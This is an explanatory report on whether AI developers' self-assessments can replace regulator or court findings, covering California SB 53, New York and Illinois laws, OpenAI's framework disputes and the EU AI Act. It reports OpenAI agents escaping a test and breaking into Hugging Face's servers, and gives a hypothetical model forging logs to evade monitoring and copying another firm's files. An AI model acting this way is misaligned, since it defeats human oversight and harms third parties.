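# Whether AI companies' own safety assessments can stand in for regulatory or court findings of compliance

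## What a company's safety assessment is and how it differs from a legal finding

A safety self-assessment is any judgement an AI company makes about the safety or lawfulness of its own system or conduct. A public finding is a determination by a regulator or court, under legal authority, that a company did or did not meet a legal duty. The two can concern the same event and use many of the same terms, especially "compliance". This is partly why people treat a company's assessment as settling a question that only a public body can decide.

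Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They test their models, publish the results, investigate what goes wrong and announce whether they followed their own rules. Few outsiders can check this work. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that development is so opaque that verifying safety falls largely to the companies themselves or to contracted evaluators who test the finished product. A customer, journalist or judge who wants to know whether a developer acted lawfully may therefore have only the developer's own documents to start from, and these serve quite different purposes.

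### The documents a company produces

Most of them refer back to the frontier AI framework, a document that a developer writes to tell its staff and the public how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. Developers had such frameworks before any legislature required them, and GovAI, a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish one. The legislative archive AGORA reproduces the act's text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

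Safety frameworks usually set capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as "High" capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. Such a model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model that could open new pathways to such harm is classed as "Critical" and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI itself runs the tests and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

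Anthropic has two such documents, so a statement that it "followed its policy" could refer to either one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company explained that its Frontier Compliance Framework would be its framework for complying with that act and other regulation, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

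A system card is a document that a developer publishes when it releases a model, to inform users, researchers and the press. It describes what the model can do, which safety tests it went through and how it performed. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report that includes details such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement, but this is only a requirement to publish, and meeting it does not mean that the state accepts the card's conclusions.

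A company's staff write the risk assessment behind the card mainly for the people who decide whether a model goes ahead. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Some companies publish such assessments. In its first Risk Report, of February 2026, Anthropic set out to evaluate "the degree to which Anthropic's AI systems pose catastrophic risk" in several categories, given what it knew of their capabilities and its own safeguards. A company could correctly judge the size of that risk without addressing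 any legal duty. Other assessments are not made public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

After an incident, a company may run or commission an internal investigation. Customers and the injured party are the obvious readers of the resulting accounts, but prosecutors now read them closely too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's blog post about the break-in was among the first things state investigators looked at.

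An outside review is often more independent than a company's own assessment, but the company usually chooses and pays the reviewer. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's board, can request outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, has separate provisions on selecting reviewers, on their timing and access, and on what the review contains. These are real checks on the company, but reviewers still have only the access it grants and no power to make legal findings.

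Self-certification is the type of company assessment closest to legal language. A company formally declares to regulators and buyers that it meets a legal requirement, without prior official approval. The name can be confusing because no independent body is involved. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, quotes a definition of certification as a statement by "an independent body" that a system has met criteria set in advance.

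### What public authorities issue

Official documents vary just as much, and most of those that make the news contain no findings. The subpoena, an order to hand over documents or give testimony, carries the least weight. It shows that an authority is seeking information and, unlike a company's own inquiry, legally obliges the recipient to respond.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), served on OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, illustrates how much a state investigation can demand. Its sixteen requests cover all documents on the intrusion and the testing that led to it, the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, and records of any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models. OpenAI must preserve anything that may be relevant. If it withholds a document as privileged, it must list the author, the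 recipients and the ground for the claim, and whoever compiles the response must attach an affidavit. The subpoena defines the incident as the events described in OpenAI's blog post and a report by Hugging Face, along with any other event that July in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a computer or account, so the inquiry is not limited to what OpenAI disclosed.

Officials announcing subpoenas sometimes describe an investigation as if it were already over. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), for example, said in a press release that it was investigating OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California's wording was more exact. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state's attorney general said that developers who fail in their responsibilities should be held legally accountable,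 and that the office was "committed to determining if that is the case here". Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*, likewise wrote that an earlier subpoena to OpenAI, from a coalition of 42 state attorneys general, appeared to be a step in gathering information rather than a formal accusation.

A complaint opens a lawsuit by alleging what happened and which laws the defendant broke. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opened the state's suit against OpenAI in November 2026. The state makes its factual allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not vouch for them first-hand, and no court has yet ruled on them. Readers are right to discount a company's report because an interested party wrote it, and the same reason applies to the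 complaint.

The first document that can count as a public finding is a decision or order from an agency with power to decide cases. The agency determines that a company broke a rule and may order it to stop, pay or change a product. The company can normally challenge the decision in court. Many authorities lack this power. Under SB 53, for example, the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and only by suing, so a judge decides the case.

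A consent settlement is harder to classify. It ends an enforcement case by agreement, and the company may accept heavier obligations than an agency would have imposed. But the settlement often includes no admission by the company and no finding of a violation. It can therefore be rather weak evidence of what the company did before, even when it is very strong evidence of what the company must do from now on.

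A judgment carries the most weight. A court issues it at the end of adjudication, after hearing both sides, establishing the facts and applying the law to them. It settles the dispute between the parties, subject to appeal, and sometimes binds them in later cases. Its significance still depends on what the court decided. If a judge dismisses a suit because the plaintiff filed it in the wrong court, the defendant wins, but the court has not ruled on whether the defendant's conduct was lawful.

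The absence of enforcement is not on this list because it is not a finding of compliance. A company's statement that no authority has found it in breach may be accurate but tell the reader very little, because the authority may not know of the conduct, may lack the staff or legal power to pursue it, or may still be investigating. Similarly, a company that files a confidential risk summary and receives no reply cannot infer that the authority found it compliant.

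### Authority, standard, procedure and effect

A company has full authority to hold back a model, delay a training run or dismiss a manager. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and that management makes the final decision. But no statute gives management the power to determine whether OpenAI broke the law.

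The principle that no one should judge their own case is much older than the AI industry. A Roman imperial decree of 376 forbade people to decide their own cases, and the English jurist Edward Coke made the idea a maxim of the common law in the seventeenth century. James Madison argued in *Federalist 10* (1787) that a man's interest in his own case "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". He thought the objection was even stronger against "a body of men", which could also describe a company.

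The rule against judging one's own case applies even when no one is dishonest. In 1852 the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, should not have sat in a canal company's case while he owned shares in the company, although nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him. A party barred from deciding its own case can still give evidence, and a developer with the logs of its own model may well be the best witness. The jurist William Blackstone held that judges must follow a statute that departs from the rule in plain words, so the rule alone does not prevent a parliament from giving a company's own assessment some legal force.

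The standard also differs, because a developer usually measures itself against a framework that it wrote and can rewrite. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reserved the option of adjusting its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced a stricter version, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Stricter rules are presumably better, but OpenAI could use the same power to loosen them. Voluntary commitments are an even softer standard. In late September 2026, leaders of the largest American AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that holds them voluntarily to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.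 Anthropic publishes its own account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. A company can keep all such commitments and still break a statute, or comply with the law while failing to keep them.

A legal standard comes from legislation or earlier decisions, and the defendant cannot amend it. SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which makes some of the company's text legally binding. The company still does not make the final decision on whether it complied.

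Company investigators have some advantages over a court because they know the systems and can start within the hour, but they seldom face an opposing party. The owner of a server that a model broke into usually cannot question the engineers, demand the emails or appeal the conclusion, and the company chooses how much of its reasoning to publish. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A public authority can compel evidence, and a court hears the other side before it decides. This protects companies too, because they can answer an attorney general's allegation before a court imposes a penalty. The court then gives reasons, and a higher court can correct them.

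A company's self-assessment can have sudden practical effects. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet the company's own safety standards, and no regulator had to act. But such a decision doesn't bind anyone outside the company, compensate anyone or close a legal case. Some statutes give a company's declaration legal effect, but that effect may be conditional. SB 53 lets developers meet their incident-reporting duties by declaring that they will follow a federal standard the state has designated for the purpose. The declaration protects a developer only to the extent that the developer meets that standard, and failure to meet it is a violation.

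### Three questions in one statement

Company statements about an incident tend to mix three separate questions: what happened, whether the company followed its own framework, and whether it obeyed the law. The company is often the best source on what happened. Whether it followed its framework depends partly on interpretation, and the company is interpreting its own text. A public body must decide whether it obeyed the law. OpenAI's reply to California's suit shows how easily an answer to one question can be offered as an answer to another. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson pointed to the company's detailed technical and independent reports and to its strengthened safeguards. These are relevant to what happened and what OpenAI did afterwards, but even excellent reports and safeguards would not settle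 the legal claims.

Tarn, an invented company, is a developer large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. On 1 March its staff discover that an unreleased model, while doing routine programming work, forged entries in an activity log to get past Tarn's monitoring and copied files from another firm's server. Tarn's engineers reconstruct the episode hour by hour, and the other firm's records match their reconstruction. Tarn's framework requires a full investigation, then a report to the authorities within thirty days. Tarn reports on 25 March and announces that it has "investigated thoroughly and acted in line with our safety framework".

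Both claims in that sentence are true. But SB 53 allows fifteen days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. The term covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If the episode qualifies, Tarn reported it nine days late. Tarn will argue that the files were trivial and that the risk of catastrophe did not increase. The Attorney General will answer that the legislature meant the law to cover exactly this kind of case, in which a model is willing to forge its own logs. A court would have to settle the disagreement, because it is about what the statute means, and more engineering work cannot resolve that.

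If Tarn's framework promised a report within five days and Tarn filed on the tenth day, it would meet the statutory deadline but break its own rule. In California, a large developer that breaks its published framework risks a civil penalty for that alone. If Tarn had made the promise only in a separate voluntary policy, SB 53 would not penalize the missed deadline itself.

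## American state laws that hold a company to its own safety framework

California's SB 53 turns a company's safety promises into legal duties. The law lists the subjects that a large AI developer must address, and the developer decides what to promise about each. If the developer breaks a promise, the state's Attorney General can ask a court to penalize it. New York and Illinois have their own versions of this approach.

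### How SB 53 works

The act covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer, and must have a safety framework, only if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write the framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, including how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk from models that its own staff use. The act does not set a threshold or prescribe a safeguard, and no official approves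 the text before it takes effect. For example, a statement that the company will bring in outside assessors whenever management thinks this useful would still describe an approach to outside assessment.

The company can also change its framework, and must review it at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, but it does not need anyone to accept the justification.

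SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable claim of compliance is not protected.

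This good-faith exception applies only to statements. If a company honestly misreads its framework, fails to follow it and announces that it complied, it may have a defence for the announcement, but the act contains no such exception for the failure itself.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The definition in AGORA's copy of the act covers four kinds of event:

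- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, the kind of incident at issue in the Tarn example.

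"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model escaping the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

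Much of what most people would call a safety incident therefore falls outside the reporting duty. The theft of a model's weights alone is not reportable if nobody is injured. In its complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI had no duty under the act to report an episode that caused neither, unless it met another part of the definition, such as the part on deception.

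Developers usually have fifteen days to report an incident, but if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. On the reporting form, the developer must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it has to interpret the definition before the state learns of the event. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

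The company's own staff are probably the act's best independent source of information. If employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the act, it may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General. A large developer must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company and update them monthly on what it is doing in response.

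The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the Attorney General can seek it, not a customer, a competitor or the owner of a damaged server. It applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties.

SB 53 leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so a developer that follows its own safety framework could still be liable for negligence or unfair business practices.

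### What the company decides and what the state decides

The company writes its own framework, sets the capability thresholds and chooses the tests for whether a model has reached them. It is also the first to interpret the framework. The state sets the subjects the framework must cover, the deadlines and the maximum penalty. If the Attorney General brings a case, a court decides whether the company complied.

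One drawback is that a company takes on more legal risk by promising more. If Tarn promises that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, it risks a penalty whenever it skips the test, while a competitor that never made the promise does not. The act does not reward the stricter framework, though publicity may encourage companies to promise more, since customers and journalists can compare the two frameworks.

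New York's RAISE Act also relies on the developer's own framework but gives a regulator a larger role. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026. From January 2027, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, will oversee large developers and be able to make rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

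The rulemaking power could matter more than the higher penalties, because a regulator may be able to use it to clarify a disputed duty for every company at once, before anyone has broken it. California's Office of Emergency Services can do very little of this, because its main rulemaking power under SB 53 is to designate a federal reporting standard that developers may follow in place of the state's.

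Illinois's SB 315 likewise imposes disclosure and reporting duties on developers, and it adds a duty to undergo outside audits.

| Law | Who writes the safety standard | Who checks | Who decides whether the company broke the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, on subjects the act lists | The developer; the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
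| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, subject to the act and the new office's rules | The developer, with oversight from the new office | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, subject to the act | The developer and an outside auditor | State authorities and the courts |

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over OpenAI's framework arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 the company published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for its new coding model, the first it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations. In one, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level,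 but could not rule it out and was treating it as High as a precaution.

The rating had consequences under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the risk and the required safeguards for each threshold. For High cybersecurity capability, the framework requires security controls, protection against misuse by customers and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If OpenAI's staff use such a model widely, it might sabotage research or disable the monitoring meant to catch it.

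The column on risk mentions autonomy, but the column on safeguards does not. In the risk column, OpenAI explained that a model able to get around its sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control of every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to accomplish something like a serious cyberattack.

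The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that the High rating alone triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reported both the allegation and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous but said the watchdog had misread it. According to OpenAI, the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In a note in the system card, the company had already given this as its "intended meaning" and promised to make it more explicit in future versions.

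Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. Calvin knows the act well but isn't neutral, since a California Legislature analysis lists Encode among the organisations behind SB 53.

OpenAI's reading is possible. The safeguards exist to address the risk in the next column, and OpenAI described the misalignment part of that risk as arising together with autonomy. It would be a little odd to require protection against a danger that a model cannot yet pose.

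Still, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI attached no condition about autonomy to the requirement. Elsewhere in the framework, it listed "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments it might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have assessed the safeguards and raised low autonomy as part of that assessment, rather than using it to argue that the requirement did not apply. The framework also has a separate entry on long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has High capability in any tracked area. If the cybersecurity requirement applied only to highly autonomous models, it would largely repeat that entry.

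Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it still has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company relied on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged in the system card that it had neither robust evaluations for long-range autonomy nor settled thresholds. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on benchmarks of autonomous task completion.

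The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage cyber scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular.

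OpenAI was also cautious about hacking ability, giving the model a High cybersecurity rating because it could not rule out that level of ability. It was less cautious about autonomy, where it accepted imperfect tests that had not demonstrated the capability and concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. It might well have reached a different conclusion if it had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy.

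OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only by reviewing activity after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, the system card contains some of the best evidence against the company.

### Who can settle an ambiguity in a company's own text

Before SB 53, a dispute over what OpenAI's framework meant mainly affected the company's reputation. OpenAI wrote the document and could reasonably claim to know what it had intended. Now a penalty may depend on what the framework means, and OpenAI's intention is only one thing for a court to consider.

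Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This clause does not fit the Codex dispute very well, because that dispute was about which safeguards the framework required, not whether it covered the model. But a company could write a broader clause that let its own committee settle every question of interpretation, and then argue that SB 53 requires compliance with that clause too. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because a legal duty to follow the framework would have little effect if the company could always decide what the framework meant.

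The act does not say how to read an unclear framework. Contract law is one possible guide, since California courts can resolve an uncertainty in a contract against the party that caused it. The same reasoning applies to a framework, even though it is not a contract, because OpenAI chose the words and could have clarified them before releasing the model. The Midas Project made a similar point.

A company could object that it should have fair notice of a rule before a court penalizes it. This objection is serious when a legislature writes an unclear rule, but weaker when the company wrote the rule itself. The company's better argument may be that if courts read every doubtful phrase in the strictest way, lawyers will tell companies to promise less, and the public may end up with frameworks that are clear but contain almost no commitments.

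OpenAI might also rely on the note in its system card. The note changed nothing if it only explained what the framework had always meant. If it narrowed OpenAI's duty, it was arguably a material modification, for which SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days. Publishing a new version would not settle whether OpenAI had complied with the old one before the change.

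A court might also have to decide which of OpenAI's documents are enforceable under the act. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines loss of control in wording close to that of SB 53. In Nolan's account of the dispute, however, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not argue that the act excluded that document.

A court would then have to treat OpenAI's conduct and its public statements separately. If the framework required the safeguards and OpenAI omitted them, the company broke the act, even if it sincerely believed otherwise. Its statement that it was confident in its compliance could still fall under the exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

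No regulator or court is known to have decided which reading is right. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Only that office can seek the penalty, so the question could stay open indefinitely.

A similar disagreement arose in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It concerned "Critical", the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches this threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached the threshold.

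The following month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had preliminary evidence that another model, the forthcoming Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. This shows that reaching the threshold was no longer a remote possibility during the dispute over the July model, though it does not prove that the critics were right about that model.

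OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Whether pausing the largest run is enough to "halt further development" also depends on how OpenAI's wording is interpreted. OpenAI can clarify the wording for later models, but only a court can make a binding decision on what the old wording required.

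### Other ways to enforce a company's promises

California also obtained safety commitments from OpenAI by agreement, before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general oversee charitable assets, so it needed to satisfy officials in California and Delaware when it sought to restructure its for-profit business. In September 2025 both attorneys general warned OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that this would be "required and enforced by our respective offices", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

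That October, OpenAI reached an agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, and KQED reports that the restructuring was tied to the agreement. The company committed to putting safety decisions ahead of financial considerations, and the nonprofit's safety committee kept its authority to hold back a model.

OpenAI negotiated the agreement with a public official, so it cannot revise the terms just by publishing a new version with a justification, as it could with an SB 53 framework. The Attorney General's leverage also comes from responsibility for the charity, and doesn't depend on the size of a model or on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But the agreement binds only OpenAI, and other developers have no similar nonprofit history for the state to use. The agreement also does not certify that OpenAI has kept its commitments. If the Attorney General and the company disagreed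 about that, they might again need a court to decide.

A company's public assurances can create liability even without a special agreement. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict controls while failing to follow its own internal policies. If the state proves this, the broken policies would help show that the assurances were misleading, whether or not the policies were part of an SB 53 framework.

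The remedies also differ. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This is far below SB 53's maximum for a single violation, although a court could find many violations. The state also wants court orders governing OpenAI's conduct and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

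### Enforcement without routine checks

SB 53's most obvious weakness is that nobody routinely verifies what a company reports. The act does not require the Office of Emergency Services to test models, inspect safeguards or compare a company's conduct with its framework. Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but they need not pass an independent audit.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. A September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that requirement among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The legislature also dropped the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers, and the Department of Technology will instead send lawmakers yearly recommendations. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the result to Nolan as a very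 low floor, under which a company picks its own safety plan, changes it as needed, and must only avoid violating it or lying about it.

Supporters answer that the act makes companies disclose more and keep promises they were once free to abandon. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, which backed the bill, said on X that it would "help us all have better data" about AI systems and their developers, Fortune (2025) reported. A press release from the office of the bill's author, California state Senator Scott Wiener, argued that turning voluntary commitments into law would level the playing field and increase accountability. Many supporters also saw the act as a first step, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

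The Codex dispute gives both sides some support. The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had published a framework and a system card that outsiders could compare. OpenAI had published such documents before SB 53, but under the act a mismatch between them could lead to a penalty. However, outsiders could not test the model's long-range autonomy under OpenAI's internal conditions or inspect the safeguards around it, so they could not check the facts on which OpenAI's defence depended.

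The Attorney General can demand such facts by subpoena, but getting them may take a long time. When the California Attorney General's Office served a subpoena in October, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would provide information about the Hugging Face incident and its response, IBTimes UK reports. In its November complaint, the office alleges that OpenAI had so far answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

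## Self-declared conformity under the EU AI Act and how authorities can overturn it

California lets a developer write its own safety standard, whereas the European Union's AI Act sets the requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In most cases, the company that makes the system decides whether it meets those requirements, signs a declaration that it does, and can start selling it without prior official approval. A public authority can later examine the system and conclude that it does not comply.

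Self-declared conformity comes from EU product safety law, which has long let manufacturers declare that goods such as toys meet European requirements. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of one, covered by a law listed in Annex I of the AI Act, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks, education or border control.

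None of the requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension if the standards are late again.

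A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without assessing it, provided it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

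The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, makes the first classification. A system with an Annex III use is high-risk by default. The provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
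- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their performance at work.

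The law firm Freshfields describes the exemption as a filter that lets providers "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk. The provider must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the reasoning if a national authority asks, but nobody has to read it before then. The Digital Omnibus also removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry, so a journalist or competitor will be able to see which condition the provider relied on, but not why it thought the condition applied.

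The Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it issued only a draft, in May. According to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the draft's main message for employers is that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even when a human makes the final choice.

Oster, an invented software company with 80 employees, releases a recruitment tool in February 2028. The tool reads CVs, gives each applicant a "fit" score and ranks applicants by score. Recruiters can open any CV, and they make every decision themselves. Filtering job applications is an Annex III use, so Oster needs the exemption. Its lawyer writes a four-page assessment concluding that the tool only does preparatory work for a human decision. Oster registers the tool and sells it as not high-risk.

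### Internal control and the declaration of conformity

If Oster had classed its tool as high-risk, it would have had to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It would then have carried out a conformity assessment to show that the tool met them.

For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider assesses conformity by internal control, a three-step procedure in Annex VI that involves no outsider. The provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

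The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE marking, which also appears on electrical goods. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines the marking as one by which "a provider indicates" conformity, so it is the provider's own claim and not a government seal.

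By signing the declaration, the provider also accepts responsibility for compliance. Authorities normally accept the declaration without checking it, but they can still open an inquiry and disagree.

### What a harmonised standard adds

The Act sets broad requirements for providers, such as achieving an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to turn these requirements into specific tests and procedures. Under Article 40, a system is presumed to meet the requirements a harmonised standard covers if it conforms to that standard and the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

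Suppose a provider follows an accuracy standard that specifies how to measure a recruitment tool's errors. The provider doesn't have to prove separately that its tool is accurate enough. An authority that disagrees has to produce evidence, perhaps that the tool makes many more errors on real CVs than on the test set.

An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity. It can also dispute whether the provider followed the standard at all, since under internal control the provider judges this itself. The legislators expected some standards to prove inadequate, and they required a national authority that restricts a system to tell other countries whether the cause was a shortcoming in a harmonised standard. The presumption also covers only the Act's requirements and, unlike the liability shields that some American lawmakers have proposed, does not by itself defeat a claim for damages.

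For now the presumption of conformity is mostly theoretical, because all but one of the harmonised standards it depends on are still in development. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff update.

### When an outside body must assess the system

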